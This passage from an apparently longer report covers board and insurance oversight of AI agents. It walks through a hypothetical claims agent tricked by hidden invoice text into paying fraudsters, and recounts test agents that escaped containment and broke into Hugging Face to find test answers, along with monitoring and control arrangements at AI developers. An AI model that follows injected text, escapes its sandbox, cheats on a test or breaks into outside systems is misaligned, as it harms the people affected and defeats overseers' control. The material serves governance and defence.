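The hypothetical insurer shouldn't assume that its own cyber policy covers the claims agent. Some policies pay only after unauthorised access to a computer system. If a fraudster sends an invoice to the insurer's invoice address and the agent makes a payment it had permission to make, there may have been no unauthorised access.

US courts have disagreed about whether crime insurance covers payments that employees were tricked into making. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Apache's policy didn't cover payments its staff had made after a fraudster's phone call and email. In 2018 another held that Medidata's policy did cover a transfer its staff had made after receiving spoofed emails. The policy wording and the facts differed between the cases, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule if an AI agent were tricked in a similar way.

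Some insurers are trying to exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions matter less for a stolen $500 than for harmful advice. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' policies and some other liability policies. It applies to claims arising from the use or development of AI. If the insurer that runs the claims agent had a policy with that wording, its directors might have no cover for a lawsuit about the agent.

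Other insurers have explicitly added AI to their policies. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer, extended its definition of a security failure to include certain failures caused by AI, and its cover for payment fraud to include deepfaked instructions. The broker should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy would pay if hidden text in an invoice caused an authorised agent to release money or disclose a file. Even if the policy covers bad payments, twenty of them come to $10,000, which could be less than the deductible. Cover for leaked medical records is probably worth more.

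Applications for cyber insurance typically ask about security measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), backups and patching. Questions about AI are newer and less standard. An underwriter pricing cover for the claims agent would need to know what the agent can access, what payments it can make, whether outsiders can send it text and what happened when somebody attacked it. The answer to a general question such as "Do you have an AI policy?" would not include this information.

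A company's answers to a cyber insurer's questions need to be accurate. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy because, it alleged, its customer International Control Services had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurance company could put its own cyber cover at risk in the same way if it wrote "we test all AI systems annually" when its testers had left out the AI claims agent.

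There is some evidence that certificates can lead to better insurance terms, but little of it concerns AI. In 2024 HITRUST announced that Lloyd's insurers would offer cyber cover on preferential terms to companies with its ordinary security certificates. AIUC links its certificate for AI agents directly to insurance, and *What is AIUC-1*, from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, describes the company as certified "with AI Insurance". But no insurer appears to have published figures showing that certified or well-tested agents cause fewer losses, so a discount could reflect a sales partnership as much as a lower risk.

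### What certificates are good for

The best reason to use certificates is that without them there would often be no check at all. A large model supplier may have thousands of business customers and can't let each of them send inspectors, but one audit can serve them all. An outside auditor can also see things that no customer would, such as how the supplier controls access to its models and whether it removes former employees' accounts.

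Certificates also make suppliers easier to compare. If two suppliers answer the insurer's security questionnaire in their own words, the insurer may favor the one that writes more confidently. SOC 2 reports share a common structure and list exceptions in roughly the same place. A yearly audit may also push a supplier to fix problems it would otherwise have left alone.

The objection to relying on certificates is that most of them reward a good process, which doesn't guarantee that a system can resist attack. Zeltser notes that even in AIUC-1, documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. A certificate can also go out of date with no visible sign. Like APRA, ETSI (2026) considers point-in-time checks inadequate for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuing assessment. It would be unfair to blame the auditor for these limits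 if the buyer never read the certificate's scope.

The objection is much stronger for the claims agent than for the supplier's offices and servers. Access rules, backups and staff training depend on people following a process, so auditing the process is a sensible way to check them. But somebody has to send the agent doctored invoices for the insurer to find out whether it pays them.

### What the supplier's certificates leave open

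Suppose the model supplier holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean SOC 2 Type II report and a recent STAR for AI Level 2 listing. The insurer's CISO reads the scope and finds that all three cover the service the insurer rents. That is good news, and the CISO can reasonably spend less time questioning the supplier about its staff and servers. None of the supplier's auditors has checked:

- whether hidden text in a repair invoice can change what the claims agent does;
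- whether the agent can open a policy record that doesn't belong to the customer who wrote in;
- whether the payment software enforces the $500 limit and the daily cap, or the agent merely has instructions to respect them;
- who at the insurer can edit those instructions;
- what the service that reads scanned invoices does with hostile text;
- whether the insurer's staff would notice an attack and could switch the agent off.

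The insurer made or approved all these choices, so it has to arrange the tests. It can hire outsiders to run them, and probably should, but those outsiders need access to the finished agent.

An AIUC-1 certificate would shorten the list only if it covered this agent with these tools. Suppose the supplier's certificate covers its own customer service agent, which uses the same model but can't open policy records or make payments. Testers may have sent that agent thousands of hostile messages, but those tests couldn't show whether the insurer's agent would send $500 to a fraudster.

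## What evidence do boards ask for, and what do they get?

Even if the insurer runs every test its claims agent needs, its directors may remain uninformed, because they see only what others show them. They can change this by asking for specific evidence. Many US directors take their questions from the same handbook.

### What the directors' handbook covers

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), which has more than 24,000 members, published the fifth edition of its *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* in April 2026. Its co-publisher, the Internet Security Alliance, is a trade group whose board consists mostly of CISOs. The handbook has six principles and 15 tools, and many of the tools are lists of questions for directors.

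Touhill (2026), in *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI*, wrote the questions on AI. Touhill directs the CERT Division, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the questions concern strategy, regulation, suppliers or attackers who use AI, but a few could produce evidence about a company's own systems:

- Are the AI systems hardened against prompt injection, data poisoning and jailbreaking, and how is each one "tested, certified, and continuously monitored"?
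- How does the company make sure that AI agents can reach only the data they have permission to use, and how does it test this?
- What happens if an AI system fails, and how does the company test its backup plan?
- Would insurance pay if an AI system harmed somebody outside the company?

These are good questions, but a CISO could answer the first without describing any tests. A busy board might accept "Our supplier is certified and we monitor the agent continuously" as a complete answer. Directors would do better to ask about testing, certification and monitoring separately.

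The question about access doesn't cover misuse of the policy records that the claims agent is supposed to open.

The handbook's tool on emerging technologies also suggests asking whether a new technology has been through independent penetration and red-team tests, and what the results were. The metrics tool suggests asking for the key findings from recent penetration tests by outside firms. The insurer's CISO could truthfully answer the metrics question with findings from a test of the customer website.

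### A sample report with no AI metrics

Touhill also wrote the handbook's sample board report. It sets out a two-page memo and a dashboard for every meeting, a 30-minute session each quarter, and a one-page update within 24 hours of the company deciding that an incident is material. NACD includes example metrics, most with targets, but none of the metrics is specific to AI.

| Example metric | Target | What it could miss at the insurer |
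|---|---|---|
| Critical assets with multi-factor authentication | Over 98% | A fraudster who emails the claims agent never has to log in |
| Critical flaws open for more than 30 days | Under 5% | Prompt injection, if nobody records it as a flaw |
| Staff who click on test phishing emails | Under 2% | What the agent does with hostile emails |
| Suppliers with a current SOC 2 Type II report | Over 90% | Whether the agent follows instructions hidden in an invoice |
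| Sensitive data classified and inventoried | Over 95% | How much of that data the agent can open |
| Average time to detect and recover from an attack | None given | Misuse that looks like the agent's normal work |

The insurer could meet every target even in a quarter when its agent was paying fraudsters. Directors who copied the sample would also not get regular answers to the AI questions that Touhill lists about 20 pages earlier.

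The gap is understandable, because the sample has to suit companies that don't use AI agents and there is no agreed set of AI security metrics to borrow. The sample also has a place for penetration test results, which could include a test of the agent. But a metric with a target gets a CISO's attention every quarter, while a general heading such as "emerging threats" can easily be filled with a paragraph about deepfakes that doesn't mention the company's own agents.

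Security teams can meet a target by making the test easier. A team that needs to get its phishing rate below 2% can send test emails that are easier to spot. The insurer's team could do the same with the claims agent by sending it invoices that any model would refuse.

### Boards talk about AI more than they measure it

In *NACD Quarterly Survey*, Sikora (2026) reports that 65% of 132 respondents from public company boards named AI as a top issue for the coming quarter, up from 27% in early 2025. NACD ran the survey from 16 to 30 June 2026, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. Much of the concern was about attackers, though one director mentioned "new attacks on AI systems". A board could discuss Mythos at length without learning anything about its own agents.

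Far fewer boards had decided what to measure. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) asked 146 respondents what their boards had done to oversee AI:

- 62% had set aside time for the full board to discuss it;
- 49% had assessed the risks;
- 23% had carried out an audit to find out where the company was using AI;
- 6%, or nine respondents, had established metrics for management's reports.

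The figures are probably higher now, but NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) still found gaps between how boards discuss risk in general and the information they need. Of the survey's 192 respondents, 92% were independent directors.

Companies also tell investors much more about AI oversight than they used to. Niemann, who helps lead the board research centre at the accounting firm EY, reviewed what 80 Fortune 100 companies voluntarily disclosed in filings up to 31 July 2025.

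| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk | 16% | 48% |
| AI among directors' qualifications | 26% | 44% |
| A board committee responsible for AI | 11% | 40% |
| AI as a separate risk factor | 14% | 36% |

Other counts differ because they cover different companies and use different definitions. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board-level oversight of AI in 2025. *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (2026) cites figures from Glass Lewis, a shareholder voting adviser, showing that about seven in ten large European companies disclosed board oversight of AI, compared with more than nine in ten for cybersecurity.

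None of these disclosures shows what evidence the directors received. The insurer could count as having a responsible committee by adding one sentence to its audit committee's charter, even if that committee never saw a test result.

### How many companies check their AI tools?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% is made up of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that checked them only once.

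The World Economic Forum's latest survey had 804 qualified respondents between 25 August and 1 October 2025, compared with 321 for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025). Chance would explain a difference of only about six percentage points between random samples of those sizes, but these samples weren't random. The latest one included academics and people from civil society as well as executives, and the mix may have changed between the two years.

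A bigger problem is that an "assessment" could be anything from two weeks of red teaming to a questionnaire the supplier filled in. Many companies may assess AI tools without attacking them, which would help reconcile the 64% with IANS's finding that most CISOs had not tested their AI systems.

CISOs' own ratings aren't conclusive evidence of security either. In another result from IANS and Artico's survey of 113 CISOs, those with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8 (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*). A mature programme may well reduce risk, but it may also just make the CISO feel better. Splunk, a security software vendor, surveyed 650 CISOs for *The CISO Report 2026* (2026), and 78% said they had created dedicated security teams for AI agents,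 though a company can easily have such a team before it has any results.

### What CISOs tell their boards

IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) found that 95% of CISOs give their boards regular updates, which last roughly 30 minutes. For 35% of boards, these updates take place only in a committee. At the insurer, the CISO would have to cover the claims agent in the same half hour as ransomware, the budget and new regulations.

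Directors seem less satisfied with reports on AI than with reports on other topics. In IANS's *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026), 47% of directors said that reports on AI and emerging technology needed improvement, while 82% rated reports on regulation satisfactory or excellent. But IANS surveyed only 17 directors, along with 663 CISOs, in December 2025, so the 47% is eight people.

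NACD has stronger evidence that directors want better reports, though not specifically about AI. In its 2025 survey, 43% of 158 public company directors said it was very or extremely important to improve the quality of management's reporting on cyber risk.

Directors may also discourage CISOs from reporting weaknesses. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, reports that 71% of boards want their companies to take more technology risk. Before such a board, a CISO whose testers have just got the claims agent to pay a doctored invoice might hesitate to spend half the meeting on it. NACD warns that a board will miss serious weaknesses if the security team feels pressure to deliver only good news, and suggests that directors ask what the reports leave out.

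### A one-page report on the claims agent

NACD and the UK government's Code both recommend cyber risk reports at least quarterly. The insurer could add a single page on the claims agent to these reports. The page below is an example with invented figures.

| Line | July to September |
|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | 14 AI systems found; 12 have a named owner; 9 tested in the past year |
| What the agent can reach and spend | Any customer's policy record; $500 a payment and $20,000 a day |
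| Tests run | To 28 August: 80 doctored invoices sent five times each, 2 payments, both from one invoice; 40 attempts to get another customer's file, none successful |
| Changes since the last test | Supplier updated the model on 9 September; agent began reading scanned attachments on 21 September |
| Overdue findings | 3 of 11 open findings; the oldest is 74 days late |
| Accepted risks | Fraud up to the daily cap: head of claims, until 31 December. Leaked files: chief executive, after legal advice, until 31 December |
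| Shutdown drill | Staff noticed simulated misuse after 3 hours 10 minutes and shut the agent down 25 minutes later |
| Incidents | One false payment of $480, found by a clerk; no known leaks |
| Independent opinion | Internal audit confirmed the payment limits and test records; it did not examine access to policy records |

A CISO could make almost any of these lines look better without improving security. An overworked team might do the same to save time, so directors don't need to assume bad faith.

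| Line | What it proves | How someone could game it | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory coverage | The company looked for its AI systems and counted them | Leave out AI features in existing software, or tools that staff adopted themselves | How did you search for systems nobody had registered, and what did you find? |
| Reach and spend | The most the agent could do, if other software enforces the limits | Copy the limits from a policy or from the agent's instructions | Who tried to exceed each limit using the agent's own account, and what stopped them? |
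| Tests run | How the agent responded to those attacks on those dates | Send easy attacks, or repeat a few many times | Who wrote the attacks, and how did they change them after the agent refused? |
| Changes | Whether the test results still describe the live agent | Count only the insurer's own software releases | Can we see the dates of every model update and edit to the instructions? |
| Overdue findings | Whether the company fixes problems on time | Move deadlines, lower severity ratings or call the problem an accepted risk | How many findings left the list without passing a retest? |
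| Accepted risks | A named person agreed to live with the risk | Use vague wording, or renew the acceptance automatically | Can the person who signed explain the worst case to us? |
| Shutdown drill | Staff caught and stopped one kind of misuse once | Warn them in advance, or start the clock at the first alert | Who knew about the drill, and when did the first bad payment go out? |
| Incidents | What the company noticed and chose to call an incident | Record false payments as ordinary fraud or clerical errors | Which complaints and false payments did you look at and exclude? |
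| Independent opinion | Somebody outside the project checked the items listed | Keep the difficult parts out of scope | What did the reviewer ask to see and not get? |

The directors should put the last question to the reviewer without the CISO or the head of claims in the room.

A board member who compares the lines can also see that the tests ended on 28 August, before the model and the agent's access to attachments both changed in September. The test results therefore describe an agent that the insurer no longer uses. The board could ask the CISO to turn off the agent's access to scanned attachments until the testers have tried them.

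Two payments in 400 attempts is an average success rate of 0.5%, but both came from the same invoice, which worked twice in five attempts. A fraudster who discovered that invoice would succeed far more often than that average.

The drill shows why a payment cap matters. At 10,000 messages a day, the agent would handle about 1,500 messages in the 3 hours and 35 minutes before staff shut it down. Forty successful payments of $500 would use up the daily cap, so the insurer couldn't lose more than $20,000 that day however slowly its staff reacted. No similar cap limits how many customers' files the agent could leak.

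The evidence about leaks is the weakest on the page. The agent can open every record, and internal audit didn't check this kind of access. The testers made only 40 attempts, so even if all of them failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. An insurer that holds medical records should probably fix this before it spends more on testing payments.

Some popular figures don't belong in a board report. "The agent blocked 12,000 attacks this quarter" might mean that more criminals are attacking, that the filter has become too sensitive, or that the supplier defines "attack" broadly. The figure doesn't show how many attacks got through.

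### Should the board see AI risk in dollars?

NACD wants management to express cyber risk in money where possible, so that directors can compare it with other risks and decide how much to spend on security or insurance. It mentions FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) as one way to do this. In FAIR, analysts estimate ranges for how often a loss will happen and how much each one will cost. They then usually simulate thousands of possible years to see how the total yearly loss varies.

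The case for estimating cyber risk in dollars is fairly strong. Hubbard and Seiersen argued in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that red, amber and green ratings hide disagreement, because two people can both say "amber" and mean very different losses. With a dollar estimate, readers can at least criticize the assumptions. NACD's sample report still includes a heat map of the top five risks, although Touhill recommends putting numbers on their business impact if possible.

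Critics can reply that nobody has enough data about AI agents to produce a reliable number. Insurers can estimate car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but companies have only recently connected agents to payment tools, and one new attack could make last year's losses a poor guide to next year's. CISOs already struggle with simpler versions of this problem. In Splunk's survey, 41% said they couldn't relate the return on security spending to the reduction in risk.

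If the claims agent received ten hostile messages a day and 1% of them succeeded, as assumed earlier, it would make about 37 false payments a year, costing up to about $18,250. The directors can easily compare this cost with the salaries the agent saves.

But a fraudster who found a reliable trick could take $20,000 a day until somebody noticed. If that took five days, the insurer would lose $100,000, more than five times the estimate for the whole year. Both calculations are correct. Which figure a director should worry about depends on how quickly staff react and how quickly fraudsters learn, and estimates of how quickly fraudsters learn are mostly guesswork.

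Leaks are even harder to price. If the agent also leaked a file in response to 1% of those messages, the yearly loss would be about $7,300 at $200 per file, or $730,000 at $20,000 per file. Someone who wanted the project approved could choose the low figure and defend it. The calculation also counts only what the insurer would pay and leaves out the harm to a customer whose medical history became public.

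Supporters of this approach also have a commercial interest. Nick Sanna, who wrote the handbook's metrics tool with two others, founded the FAIR Institute and is president of SAFE Security, which sells software for calculating cyber risk in money. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and one of the tool's suggested questions is whether anyone has independently validated the company's model, which will usually not be the case for AI agents.

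A dollar estimate is useful for the payment risk because the cap sets a real maximum for the insurer. For leaks, the board would learn more from the number of records the agent can open and the results of attempts to extract them. If the CISO presents a dollar estimate for leaks anyway, the directors should ask for the range and the assumption that changes it most.

### How technical do directors have to be?

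NACD leaves open whether a board needs a cyber expert. Its main argument for having one is independence, because a board without any expertise has to rely on management's description of its own work. An expert might notice straight away that the claims agent's payment limit exists only in its instructions.

However, the other directors may stop paying attention to cybersecurity once they have an expert to defer to. A board that reserves a seat for cybersecurity might also face pressure to reserve seats for AI, climate and other emerging issues. In 2022, the SEC proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but it dropped this requirement from its final rules in 2023.

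It also isn't clear what counts as an "AI expert". *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) breaks down EY's figures, in which 35% of the companies said at least one director had AI expertise. Niemann found that this experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certification in AI ethics. A director who once ran a fraud team might ask better questions about the claims agent than a director with either of those backgrounds.

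Senior leaders' general understanding of AI risk does seem to matter to CISOs. Security Today's *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* (2026) reports that 80% of CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk described that understanding as "fair or good", compared with a share 32 percentage points lower among pessimists. However, "fair" is not a high standard, and optimistic CISOs may rate their colleagues more generously.

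For most boards, a reasonable minimum is that several directors can ask the follow-up questions about the one-page report and recognise an evasive answer. They can ask who tried to exceed the payment limit without knowing how a language model works, but they need an outside adviser to help judge some of the answers, especially about whether the attacks were hard enough. If the board hires that adviser itself, it doesn't have to rely on someone the CISO chose.

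### Does board oversight make companies more secure?

NACD describes the handbook's six principles as "independently validated" and says they have been shown to improve security budgeting and outcomes. It doesn't name a study where it makes this claim. The Internet Security Alliance has made similar claims for years and has cited evidence including a PwC survey and modelling by MIT researchers.

PwC's *Global State of Information Security Survey 2016* covered more than 10,000 executives and technology managers. PwC noted that boards appeared to be following NACD's guidance, and reported that security spending rose by 24% as more boards joined budget discussions. This somewhat supports the claim about budgets, although spending could have risen anyway after the large breaches of those years. It is weak evidence about outcomes, since a company can spend more on security without becoming harder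 to attack.

The MIT model predicted fewer incidents at companies that followed the principles. A model can show how better oversight might reduce attacks, for example by getting money to the security team sooner. But its prediction depends on its assumptions, so it can't replace a comparison of what happened at real companies.

Neither could have tested the fifth edition. When PwC ran its survey, the handbook had five principles and no tool about AI agents. Nobody has shown that advice that helped boards fund password controls also helps them oversee a claims agent, though it might.

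Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues found in a 2016 paper in the *Journal of Information Systems* that companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach than companies without one. The link was mainly due to younger committees and weakened as committees became more established.

The committees didn't necessarily cause the breaches. Some boards probably set one up because they already expected trouble, and a company that pays more attention may also discover more attacks. Studies that favor boards have the same problem, because well-run companies tend to have both careful directors and good security teams. Diligent, which sells software to boards, and Bitsight, which sells security ratings, reported in 2024 that companies had better ratings when their cyber expert sat on the committee responsible for cyber risk. Bitsight bases its ratings largely on what it can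 observe from outside a company, so the ratings wouldn't reveal that an AI agent could open every customer's file.

A convincing study would follow many companies before and after their boards changed what they asked for, and compare them with similar companies whose boards did not. It would also need to count attacks the same way throughout, because better monitoring can make a company look less secure by finding more attacks. Cyber insurers may be best placed to do this, since they see both applications and claims.

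The insurer's board can run a much easier check on itself. Once a year, the chair could go through the minutes and list the decisions that changed because of a security report, such as a lower payment limit, a delayed launch or money for a retest. If four quarterly reports on the claims agent led to no such decision, the reports probably left out something the directors needed, or nobody asked a follow-up question, though the agent might be unusually well run.

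## How do the boards of AI developers check their own systems?

The insurer's directors worry that a fraudster will manipulate the claims agent. Directors of an AI developer share that worry, but one of their models might also break into another company's computers with no fraudster involved.

Developers also run their most capable models before anyone else can. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a cut-off date of 15 July, when only its own staff could use its most capable model. Customers and their auditors can't test a model like that. Developers also switch off some safeguards to measure the most a model could do for someone who misused it. A developer's board therefore depends on the company's own staff at the stage when the fewest outsiders can check what they say.

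### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never meant to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep both models off the open internet, but agents running on them got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

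The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a security test; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline |
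| 7 July | Security tests resumed | Ran them with some new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents reached the open internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems | Did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an unidentified AI system | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to its own agents | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
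| 21 July | The public learned whose agents they were | Published a statement |

The August dates in some coverage are those of OpenAI's later accounts, which it gave in a conference presentation on 5 August and in the technical report on 26 August.

Hugging Face said the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It said it had found no tampering with the public models on its site, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did so on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and announced it three days earlier.

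Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagrees with the many headlines that described the agents as "rogue". In his view, OpenAI gave the agent a task and it cheated. This explanation offers directors little reassurance, since every company that uses agents gives them tasks.

### What the authorities asked for

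On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a letter from 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that the states told the company to keep all records of the intrusion and warned that it "may have violated State and federal law". Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Rep. Greg Casar had asked for the agents' logs, and in a follow-up letter his office called OpenAI's 31 August reply "insufficient" because the company had not released them.

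Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents got into other companies' systems.

The demand for records matters more to directors than the strong language. In the Marriott and SolarWinds cases, Delaware judges gave weight to outsiders having committed the crime. OpenAI's directors would find that argument much harder to use, because their own company's software carried out the intrusion. If an attorney general showed that OpenAI had broken a law, and the records showed that directors had known of the danger, shareholders would have a claim closer to the kind that courts allow to proceed.

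### Why the early alerts didn't stop the tests

OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in. People looked at both, and on 5 July they found clear evidence that agents had taken over internal software. They repaired what they found and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the full significance of the agents' behaviour at the time. A board committee that gets its information from those leaders is unlikely to have known more.

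OpenAI says its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but a company that improves its monitoring after an incident should expect the new version to catch that incident, so this is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

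OpenAI also reran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure sometimes fell more than a hundredfold. This is good for customers, but it also means a board could read excellent test results for the product and learn almost nothing about the research environment.

OpenAI also brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days in total at its offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That week covers the break-in but leaves out both early alerts and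 the response after 19 July. An outside opinion on how OpenAI handled the alerts and the response would probably have helped the board more than further detail about the agents.

### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, recommend safeguards. Executives can accept or reject the advice, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release.

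Few board committees have a power that strong, but it applies to releases, and nobody planned to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) then set out reviews at earlier stages. A model now needs one before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, with evidence for each step.

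A safety case is easier to challenge than a list of tests. One step in the claims agent's safety case might be that the agent can't pay out more than $20,000 a day, because the payment software enforces a cap and testers with the same access as the agent failed to exceed it. A director can ask who the testers were, or whether the agent has another way to move money. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it is clear which part of the argument fails.

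OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sensibly requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. These conditions serve the same purpose as the expiry terms in a recorded risk acceptance.

OpenAI can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is impressively fast, but the problem in June was that on-call staff decided not to order a halt. OpenAI's response to a later incident is better evidence of change. In September its containment failed again and another research model gained limited internet access, but this time the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

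### What the EU code and SB 53 add

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. (These are separate from the Act's duties for high-risk systems.) The code asks a developer to divide up four jobs:

- **Oversight** of the most serious risks goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
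- **Ownership** of those risks goes to senior executives.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to people such as a chief risk officer, who don't run the business units that create the risks.
- **Assurance** that the arrangements work goes to internal audit or outside assessors.

This is close to the Three Lines Model. The code also expects independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. A developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about the model's involvement.

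For EU purposes, OpenAI assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland. Material changes to its framework go to both them and the Safety and Security Committee. The Irish directors are legally close to the regulator but presumably far from the research environment, so they need a reliable way to hear about alerts like the one on 27 June.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal governance, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. A developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

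SB 53 does not require an outside audit, and its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Most of the categories involve death or injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it is debatable whether the law required OpenAI to report it. A board that heard only about legally reportable incidents might not have learned of the intrusion.

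### What METR made of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic argued in its August risk report that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and only secondarily because of safeguards or training.

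They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

If a reviewer told the insurer's board that the claims agent was unlikely to lose much money, but only because it couldn't pay more than $500 at a time, the directors could accept that for now. They would have to reopen the question as soon as somebody proposed raising the limit. An AI developer's board would face the same problem more often, because developers raise their models' capabilities every few months.

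Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company can have good reason to withhold examples that might help an attacker. But if the missing material is mostly unfavorable, readers of the public version will be too confident, even if every sentence in it is true.

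In May, METR (2026) had previously concluded that an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In November, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

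### Assessors inside the building

For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Developers have since begun to give some assessors more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

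In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August | Model behaviour from 7 to 13 July, over six days on site | Redact | Removed nothing else important to the conclusions, beyond what the assessors noted |
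| METR on Anthropic's misalignment report, October | The internal report | Veto or redact | Neither |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November | Whatever each agreed scope allows | Redact confidential information and ask for delays | Nothing reported yet |

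The third row shows that more access does not settle the matter, because the assessors learned more than before but readers had to take more of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors.

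METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is hidden even though they can't check it.

### Is an assessor independent if the company can end its access?

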